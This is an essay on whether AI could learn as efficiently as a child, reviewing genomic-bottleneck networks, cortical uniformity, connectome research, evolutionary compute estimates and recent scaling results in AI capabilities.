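The size of the genome gives only a rough idea of how long an equivalent computer program would be. A programmer might have to write extra code for things that chemistry does on its own, such as folding proteins into shape. But many genes deal with growing and feeding living tissue, which a computer doesn't need. If these two differences roughly cancel out, the program is at most tens of megabytes long. People do write software of that size, but it is not a small job. For comparison, Turing allowed only 125 megabytes for the entire adult mind.

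### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects it is useful. A small genome can hold only fairly general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could apparently have given us a larger one.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with artificial networks. A large network does the task, and one or more much smaller networks act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, a small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers

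1. trained the large network briefly on its task;
2. trained the small networks to reproduce the resulting connection strengths;
3. replaced the large network's connections with the ones that the small networks produced;
4. repeated the process, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

They then tested the large network as the small ones had generated it, without further training.

| Task | How much smaller the genome was | Score without further training | Score of a fully trained network |
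|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent. In the video game BeamRider, a network built from a genome 3,570 times smaller than itself got nearly the full score from its first game.

So a short description can contain a lot of innate ability. These networks started with a higher score, but from there they improved no faster than a network that had reached the same score from a random start. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random.

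The bottleneck did help in some other cases. A network needed 3.2 passes through the data to get half of a set of house numbers right when its first layer came from a genome trained on photographs, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied the layer directly. In a simulation of a running animal, ordinary networks often learned to make the animal slide along on its back, while those generated from a genome made it run normally and adapted faster to stronger gravity.

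*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a memory task. The network that does the task consists of identical modules, and it gets another module whenever it has to remember a longer string of bits. With 80 neurons per module and strings of up to 40 bits, ordinary training has to set about 240,000 connections between modules. With the paper's method, a smaller network generates these connections. It has roughly 3,000 parameters and hardly grows as the task gets harder.

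In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. But only 65 of the random networks were competent, and the two groups also differed in connection strength.

These results make it more believable that a good starting state has a short description, but they don't show that such a description is easy to find. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent and put what the large network learned back into its genome, whereas animals don't inherit what their parents learned. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) instead uses simulated evolution to search for a compact generator that produces a working network at every age. All these networks are tiny compared with a brain.

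### One algorithm for the whole cortex?

The program would be even shorter if the brain reused the same parts. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, performs the same basic operation. He thought that whether an area handles sight or sound depends on what it is connected to. This idea developed into the hypothesis that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same learning algorithm, which is known as cortical uniformity.

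Byrnes believes that every part of the cortex runs the same algorithm, and argues that this implies learning from scratch, the hypothesis that a brain region starts with no useful content and acquires all of it within a lifetime. Different parts of the adult cortex handle vision, language and planning. If they all run the same algorithm, they must have become different mainly by learning from different inputs.

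The length of the program depends more on whether the cortex is uniform than on whether it learns from scratch. As Byrnes says, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms could still learn everything from scratch. Programmers would then have to discover 50,000 algorithms, even though they wouldn't have to supply any knowledge.

A uniform structure doesn't always mean that learning is involved. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* found that part of the fruit fly's brain repeats the same circuits across a hexagonal grid, much like a convolutional network. Yet growing up in darkness makes almost no difference to the fly's visual system. This doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, because the fly's repeated circuits all do the same job in different parts of the visual field, while areas of the cortex do different jobs.

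The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons destroyed one of the places where fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to a relay station deep in the brain. Fibres from the eye then grew into this relay station, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed patches of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does.

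In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept that the ferrets could see with this pathway. When the animals had to rely mainly on the pathway, they could tell a light from a sound, and they lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. But the test only required them to notice a light, not to judge the angle of a line. The auditory and visual cortex also have similar circuits to begin with, and nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, whose circuits are different, could have done the same.

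Makin and Krakauer conclude that the auditory cortex applied a general operation to a new input rather than taking on a new function. This counts against the view that the cortex can do anything, but it supports Mountcastle's idea, at least for the sensory areas.

### When the visual cortex has nothing to see

In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex responds to braille, sounds, speech and arithmetic. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled the number of mistakes blind people made when reading braille. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, is a blank slate at birth. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites brain scans of blind braille readers in support of this view.

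Makin and Krakauer are not persuaded that other functions take over the visual cortex in blind people. They point out that the effects of magnetic pulses spread to other parts of the brain, and that some "visual" areas respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas also tend to keep their speciality in blind people. For example, one that responds to the sight of body parts also responds when blind people feel a model of a hand. Surgeons have removed cataracts from children who had been blind from birth for up to 12 years. The children had some vision immediately, and were fooled by an illusion in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. This would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

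Experiments on deaf cats support the same conclusion. Researchers cooled small parts of the cats' brains to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds left the cats almost unable to locate things by sight on one side. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first reach the cortex, had no effect on their vision. The area that normally locates sounds was still being used to locate things, but by sight instead of hearing.

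Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* that this doesn't easily explain the results for language and arithmetic. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar and to harder sums, and neither grammar nor arithmetic has much to do with seeing. They also report that the visual cortex keeps much of its map-like organisation even in people born without eyes.

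Scans of 475 infants in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* suggest how both findings could be true. Activity in the infants' secondary visual areas was more closely linked to activity in the prefrontal cortex than to activity in the areas for hearing and touch. Blind adults show the same pattern, while sighted adults show the reverse. So the usual adult pattern seems to depend partly on seeing, although the basic layout does not.

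Overall, the evidence favours a weaker version of uniformity, in which the areas have similar circuits but inherit different settings and long-distance connections. Programmers would then need one learning algorithm and a wiring plan. That is more work than Mountcastle's proposal would require, but far less than writing a separate program for every area.

### Newborn animals and thousands of cell types

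Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. In his view, animals learn quickly because evolution has already extracted most of what they need from the lives of "countless quadrillions" of ancestors.

If a child machine needed abilities like these, programmers would have to write or rediscover a lot of specific content. But a machine can do intellectual work without being able to dig a burrow, and human babies can't walk for about a year. Byrnes also thinks behaviour at birth comes mainly from the steering subsystem. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. Innate behaviour therefore doesn't show that the cortex has much built in.

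Brain cell atlases published in 2023 give some idea of how much evolution had to specify. They divide the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,300 types and those of the human brain into more than 3,000. Marblestone notes that the steering subsystem has a much greater variety of cell types than the cortex. Two cells that must connect without any learning have to recognise each other by the molecules on their surfaces, so each reflex tends to need cell types of its own. The cortex seems to have about enough types for a learning algorithm and its settings. He compares the cortex to a transformer, which takes hardly more code to build with eight layers than with three.

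If Marblestone is right, most of the program specifies rewards and reflexes, and the learning algorithm is short. Programmers building an AI might have to recover many of those rewards if his hunch about them is right, but could leave out most of the rewards and reflexes if Byrnes is right that a simple reward function is enough.

### Untrained networks that resemble the brain

In 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University compared untrained networks' responses to pictures with brain activity in people and other primates looking at the same pictures. According to Digital Watch's *New findings reveal untrained AI can mirror human brain responses*, making convolutional networks larger brought their responses closer to the brain's, but making transformers and fully connected networks larger had little effect. Part of the way the brain represents images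 may therefore come from a simple wiring pattern, which would take up very little space in a genome.

However, a network can resemble the brain without being useful. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched the first visual area of the human cortex better than a trained one did. But the correlation was only 0.053, where 1 is a perfect match, and there was no clear difference in a higher visual area. The untrained network recognised 10 per cent of pictures, no better than guessing, while the trained one recognised 75 per cent. The finding makes the wiring for early vision look simpler, but it has little bearing on how hard it is to find the learning algorithm.

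### Why a short program may be hard to find

A thief trying to open a lock with ten dials, each with ten digits, may need 10 billion tries if nothing happens until all the dials are right. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 100 tries are enough. The combination is equally short in both cases, but the search is 100 million times longer without the clicks.

Finding the child program is easier if a partly correct version works a little better than a wrong one. Researchers have improved existing neural networks step by step, which suggests that this is often true. But some ideas may be useless until several others are in place. Tests can also take a lot of computation. Giving one candidate a whole childhood would take 10^24 FLOP at Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, so testing a thousand would take twice as much as training Grok 4 did. Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime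 anchor”*, expects researchers to need only one or two full runs, along with many small experiments, as they did for GPT-3.

Cotra's report includes two estimates of what a search might cost. The genome anchor treats the genome as a set of about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one per byte, which training has to find. Each run of the learner takes as much computation as a brain, and feedback comes only after a long stretch of experience. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved:

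10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × more than 10^16 seconds ≈ 10^41 FLOP

| Estimate | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10^27 | 2 times |
| A million simulated childhoods of three years, in the style of Dupoux and colleagues | 10^29 | 200 times |
| Genome anchor | 10^33 | 2 million times |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 200 trillion times |

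Cotra gave the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent of the weight each. Byrnes objects to the genome anchor because he thinks of the genome as source code, which programmers write by working out what it should do rather than searching for it byte by byte. His objection holds if people can understand the brain's algorithm. If they can't, they may have to run an automatic search, and the compute needed could be anywhere between the lower and upper rows.

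The evolution anchor may be far too high, because evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence and most of the animals in the calculation were tiny worms. People often treat it as an upper limit, on the grounds that repeating evolution would be sure to work. But it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in, and it assumes that evolution would produce intelligence again.

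### From apes to people

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived roughly 6 or 7 million years ago, or about 250,000 generations ago. Since then the human brain has roughly tripled in size. The two genomes differ in about 35 million single letters. Around half of these changed on the human side, and most of the changes probably have no effect. Marblestone says only a tiny number of genes account for the difference between the two species. He thinks they may have enlarged the cortex and adjusted the reward function, without changing how the cortex works.

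Zador makes a similar argument on a longer timescale. Vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years and the basic plan of the neocortex for at least 100 million, but modern humans for only a few hundred thousand. He knows of no principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks. He concluded in 2019 that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add to an AI with a mouse's abilities. Language models have since acquired much of both without a mouse's physical skills. This supports his view that language and reasoning aren't especially hard, but doesn't support his view that an AI needs a mouse's abilities first.

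The short interval suggests that the step from ape to human needed little new software. It doesn't show how hard it was for evolution to produce apes.

### Observers only see evolution succeed

In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that anyone who asks whether evolution can produce intelligence must live on a planet where it did. This weakens the argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. In a large enough universe, there will be observers whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or only one in a trillion, and all of them will see that evolution succeeded on their planet. If the true figure is one in a trillion, someone who repeated evolution in a computer should expect to need about a trillion attempts, or 10^53 FLOP in total.

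How much this weakens the argument depends partly on a dispute about probability. Some philosophers hold that, other things being equal, we should consider a universe more likely if it contains more observers. On that assumption, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But the assumption has odd consequences, such as letting us be almost certain that the universe is enormous without making any astronomical observations.

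Timing provides evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson showed that if intelligence requires several extremely unlikely steps, then on the rare planets where they all happen in time, the steps tend to be spread out fairly evenly, however unlikely each one is. With five such steps and a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years, the average gap would be about 800 million years, and the chance that a particular gap is 7 million years or less would be under 1 per cent. So the step from ape to human probably wasn't one of the extremely unlikely ones.

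Abilities that evolved more than once are also informative, because our existence didn't depend on what happened in other branches of the tree of life. Crows make tools, although birds have no six-layered cortex. Octopuses solve puzzles, and the last ancestor they share with us, which lived more than 500 million years ago, had at most a simple nervous system. So evolution seems able to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals without extraordinary luck. The origin of life and of complex cells may have needed such luck, but AI researchers don't have to repeat those steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection from observer selection loses some or all of its force, depending on how the dispute about probability is resolved.

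## Can brain research reveal the learning algorithm?

If researchers could work out the brain's learning algorithm by studying the brain, they wouldn't have to repeat the evolutionary search that produced it. AI has taken some basic ideas from brain research, but not the method used to train today's models. Neuroscientists can't yet fully explain even a circuit of about thirty neurons. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI needs only the brain's learning algorithm, which may be far simpler than the brain itself. This is probably true, but a simple algorithm can still be hard to find with the tools neuroscientists have.

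### What AI has taken from the study of brains

The first neural networks came from ideas about the brain. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger with use. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, his proposal inspired Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, which learned by adjusting the weights of its connections based on whether its predictions were right.

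Convolutional networks have a similar origin. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details, starting with lines. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with the same arrangement, and in 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. But these networks use identical weights at every position in the picture, and a brain has no obvious way to keep separate synapses identical.

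Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, came partly from research on animals. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from a reward only as far as it surprises them. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to rewards that come later:

new V(now) = old V(now) + α × [r + γV(next) − old V(now)]

V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, α sets the step size, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the surprise. If a bell always comes before food, the food is a surprise at first. Later the bell is the surprise, and the learner expects the food.

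Neuroscientists then used the idea to explain recordings from the brain. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that fired when juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal that came before the juice instead, and they went quiet if the juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the surprise term behaves the same way. Neuroscientists now also use artificial networks as models of the brain. One of them, Jenelle Feather, told Quanta Magazine that today's networks are much more like parts of a real brain than any earlier models.

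The two most important advances for language models drew much less on brain research. Backpropagation, which became popular after a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, is an application of calculus. Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer in 2017. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The researchers called this comparison "attention", a term from psychology, but they borrowed little else from that field.

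The study of brains and behaviour has helped AI several times, mostly with general ideas that engineers could turn into something quite different. These ideas came from watching animals learn or recording from a few cells, and none required a detailed map of a brain.

### Why learning rules that suit neurons haven't beaten backpropagation

Backpropagation is also an unlikely description of what neurons do. Suppose a signal x passes through two connections in a row, with strengths w₁ and w₂, so that the output is w₂w₁x. If the output is too low by an amount e, backpropagation changes the first connection in proportion to

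e × w₂ × x

Adjusting the first connection therefore requires information about the strength of the second, which is further along. A computer can look this up in memory, but nobody knows how a synapse could get it.

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced w₂ in this formula with a fixed random number. This works on simple tasks, because w₂ gradually comes to agree with the random number, but it works badly on hard ones. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their network got about 93 per cent of the photographs wrong, compared with about 71 per cent for the same kind of network trained with backpropagation. A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation's accuracy by having the backward connections learn to match the forward ones.

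Most of these rules approximate the changes that backpropagation calculates exactly, so they can usually match it at best. They also solve a problem that ordinary chips don't have. Backpropagation works out the effect of every parameter with about twice as much computation as a prediction takes. Trying a small change to each parameter separately would need no backward signals, but it would take a billion predictions in a network with a billion parameters. Other rules require the network to settle over many steps for every example. When Hinton proposed a rule in 2022, he said it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well, but suggested it might be useful on very low-power hardware.

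These results show that imitations of backpropagation built to suit neurons are no better than the original on a graphics card. They don't show that the brain's algorithm is worse. If the brain learns in a fundamentally different way, as Byrnes believes, these rules may be based on the wrong algorithm.

### Thirty neurons in a lobster

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of nerve cells that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that it has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species. The ganglion produces two rhythms, one that repeats about every second and another every 5 to 15 seconds.

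Marder (2015) describes in *Understanding Brains* how hard it was to work out even a small part of a lobster's neural wiring. In the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen recorded from three kinds of neuron and realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits would explain the recordings. They found the right one by using light to disable individual neurons. One kind of neuron inhibited another through the third, not directly as it had seemed.

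The wiring didn't explain the rhythm either. Marder mentions a computer model with five neurons in which three quite different mechanisms produce almost the same change in behaviour. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that a circuit has far more adjustable properties than its rhythm has features, so many different circuits can produce the same rhythm. Some of the most important properties don't appear in a wiring diagram. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) simulated three of the ganglion's neurons and found that the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical currents. According to *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*, early diagrams of simple nervous systems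 also left out the many chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses behave.

The roundworm *C. elegans* presents the same difficulty. Biologists have mapped all 302 of its neurons, but *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* reports that the connections alone don't predict how the whole system produces behaviour.

### Could neuroscientists understand a games console?

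In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a processor that engineers already understand, the 6502 used in early Atari and Apple machines. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the state of each one at every moment. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours.

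| Method | What it found | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped every game, while some stopped only one | No transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*; each does a small general job, such as helping to add |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few seemed to respond strongly to brightness | They had no direct role in setting it |
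| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | They were by-products of the computation |
| Use past activity to infer which parts affect which | Some real influences | It missed some obvious ones |
| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | The clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | This says little about how the chip processes information |

None of the methods led to the much better explanation an engineering student could give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

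Jonas and Kording simulated only the start-up of each game, and say that simpler tasks, such as repeating one sum, would have made the results more meaningful. They also warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. A more important limitation for the question of how children learn is that the 6502 doesn't learn, so the experiment couldn't test whether these methods would find a learning rule. But the experiment does show that complete data aren't enough if nobody has a good idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording say that if the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model, which experiments could then test.

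### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees that the details of the brain may be nearly impossible to understand. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes an electronic circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson produced by simulated evolution in 1996. It relied on stray electrical effects and ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes expects neurons to rely on many effects of this kind.

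His main argument is that a programmer can ignore the tricks. If a brain circuit does something useful, he thinks people can understand what it does and why, and write ordinary code that does the same. The lobster's ganglion is very complicated, but he would use one line of code to produce the same kind of rhythm.

He is most confident about the cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform machine that builds a predictive model and uses it to get rewards. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and then it would have no tidy explanation. He therefore expects the principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons.

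Today's language models support part of this argument. The code that trains one is short compared with its parameters, and engineers can use that code without knowing in detail what the trained network does. But they wrote the code themselves, whereas Byrnes needs researchers to work out a training method from a system that already exists. It helps that researchers can watch a brain while it is learning.

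The comparison with the lobster is also less helpful than it looks. Any formula that produces the lobster's rhythm will do, because only the output matters. For the cortex, researchers want to know how the brain's algorithm differs from theirs. "Builds a predictive model and uses it to get rewards" doesn't tell them, because it describes EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 as well as the cortex, and neither system learns like a child. Measuring neurons in more detail might not help either. Byrnes himself thinks the brain's algorithms may be badly suited to neurons, and that evolution may have had to force them to fit. In that case, much of what neuroscientists measure would be workarounds for the poor fit.

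If Marblestone is right that children's efficiency depends on innate rewards, researchers would also have to understand the parts of the brain where Byrnes least expects a simple explanation. Byrnes calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that plenty of neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks many of them mean explaining every calculation the brain makes, which he agrees could take that long.

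### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the connections between them. A learning rule says how those connections change. One simple possibility is

change in strength = η × activity before the synapse × activity after it × reward signal

where η is again a step size. A connectome gives a rough idea of each synapse's strength at the moment the animal died, but none of the quantities on the right. Many different rules could have produced the same strengths.

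The map can still eliminate some learning rules. If a rule requires an error signal at a synapse and no nerve fibre could bring one there, the rule is probably wrong. The sizes of synapses also give clues about how the brain learns. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues looked at places in a rat's hippocampus where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two were nearly the same size. Since both had received the same signals, this suggests that synapses' history of activity determines how large they grow.

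The largest attempt to get algorithms from a map of the cortex is MICrONS, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2016 to improve machine learning. Its researchers published their main results in April 2025. One of the papers, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), describes how they recorded more than 70,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced and mapped the same cubic millimetre of its brain. According to the Allen Institute, the map contains about 200,000 cells and more than 523 million connections.

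*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used these data to show that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, as Hebb's idea would predict. But Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial networks they had trained on a simple task, so the pattern doesn't show whether the mouse learns by Hebb's rule, by something like backpropagation or in some other way.

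*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes another product of MICrONS, an artificial network that predicts how the mouse's neurons respond to new kinds of images and video. The network learned from recordings of the neurons' activity, and it imitates what an adult mouse's visual cortex does, but not how the cortex learned to do it. A former manager of the programme writes in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* that its researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million. But the programme hasn't supplied a learning algorithm that the leading AI models use.

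A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the mapped piece, according to the BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to correct the computer's mistakes. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* now suggests it would take about five years and cost $100 million, because there are better ways to enlarge and colour tissue and an AI tool does the checking.

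### Flies that can add

Research on the fruit fly is much further along. Researchers published a complete wiring map of a female's brain in 2024, and a team from the Janelia Research Campus and Google has since mapped a male's, with more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female's map to simulate her brain with very simple neurons, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. So a wiring map can reveal a lot about innate behaviour. But the simulation couldn't learn, because the strengths of its connections were fixed.

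Other researchers keep the fly's wiring and add their own learning method. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, turned the male fly's wiring map into an artificial network and trained only the strengths of its connections. The trained network solved 92.8 per cent of new addition problems. Networks with shuffled connections, in which each neuron kept the same number of connections, solved 67.9 per cent. On a language task with 100 words, the original wiring scored 61.6 per cent and the shuffled wiring 44.2 per cent.

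Flies don't add, so their wiring seems to be a useful starting state for tasks beyond those it evolved for. But shuffling the wiring also destroys any tendency of neurons to form local groups. An artificial network with similar groups might do just as well, even if it resembled a fly's brain in no other way.

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network based on the fly's visual system that recognises 99.3 per cent of handwritten digits with about 80,000 parameters. That is roughly a hundredth of the number in ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, though the fly-based network needs more arithmetic. The comparison exaggerates the network's advantage, because ResNet18 is far larger than this task requires. In 1998 LeCun and his colleagues got about 99 per cent with a network of 60,000 parameters.

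These experiments provide evidence about the starting state, not the learning algorithm. To study the algorithm, researchers would need to record the same synapses before, during and after an animal learns something, then map the surrounding tissue.

### Flourish

Flourish, a company Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded in 2025, is betting that maps and recordings of the brain will lead to the algorithm. It has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the rest from investors including Alphabet's GV and Lux Capital, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites Wired. Reardon, a neuroscientist, had earlier sold Meta a company that reads nerve signals at the wrist.

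Flourish plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a repeating unit of the cortex. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that the founders are looking for the brain's "core algorithm" and want to run the resulting AI on 20 to 50 watts. They reportedly expect a breakthrough within five years. Before then, they plan to release a continuously learning model for consumer devices. Flourish has not shown a working system that matches its ambitions.

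The plan makes most sense if cortical uniformity is roughly true, since otherwise there may be no single core algorithm. Electron microscopes will give Flourish the kind of map that MICrONS already has, so Flourish's success may depend more on whether it can measure learning as it happens. Its main stated goal is to save energy, but a chip that uses as little power as a brain could still need far more data than a child.

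### From understanding the algorithm to using it

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that if someone finds the brain's learning algorithm, companies could plausibly take less than ten years to use it on an industrial scale and train it into AI that transforms the world. By "plausibly" he means a probability of more than about 25 per cent. He assumes that people can understand the algorithm and that it is fundamentally different from today's neural networks.

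Byrnes bases the estimate on the seven years that deep learning took to get from AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, to GPT-2. The main software libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came out during that period, as did Google's first specialised chip. He reduces the seven years to between three and six because developers of a new algorithm could draw on existing data centres, investors and engineers. He then allows up to five years for training.

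The seven years depend heavily on where he starts counting.

| Starting point | Years to GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues' paper on backpropagation, 1986 | 33 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 7 |
| The transformer, 2017 | 2 |

Byrnes means his estimate to start when researchers understand the algorithm. For deep learning, that was arguably 1986, since AlexNet was a convolutional network trained with backpropagation. He could reply that fast chips and large data sets were missing then and exist now, which is a good reason not to expect another 33 years. But in 1986 nobody could be sure that only chips and data were missing. A correct theory of the brain might also look unimpressive at first, and companies might not invest much until it beat their existing models at something.

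The end point is questionable too. GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph, but few businesses had a use for it. ChatGPT, the first language model that very large numbers of people used, appeared in late 2022, ten years after AlexNet. But Byrnes made his estimate in 2021, before AI could write much of the software, so the engineering might now take less time than he expected.

His estimate also leaves out the time it takes to find the algorithm. The history of deep learning is little help in estimating that time, because its researchers didn't have to work out backpropagation by studying a brain.

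## Has scaling made the argument unnecessary?

AI companies scaled up their models without first finding out how children learn. By December 2026 they had models that could prove famous conjectures and finish software tasks that take a programmer more than a working day. Scaling has therefore achieved much that some cognitive scientists doubted it could. But the models still misread simple pictures and don't retain what they learn on the job. How much these weaknesses matter depends on how much human work is common enough for companies to train models for it in advance.

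### From thirty seconds to twelve hours

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions this work alongside a gold-medal performance in the world finals of a programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow.

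For software, the best-known measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
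| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure could be anything from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. So going from 40 minutes to 12 hours was probably a greater achievement than going from 4 minutes to 40.

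Newer models have gone further. Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Ordinary work seems to be harder for the models than such projects suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart implies. METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check,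 while people in an office may disagree about what needs doing and whether it was done well.

### What the sceptics got wrong

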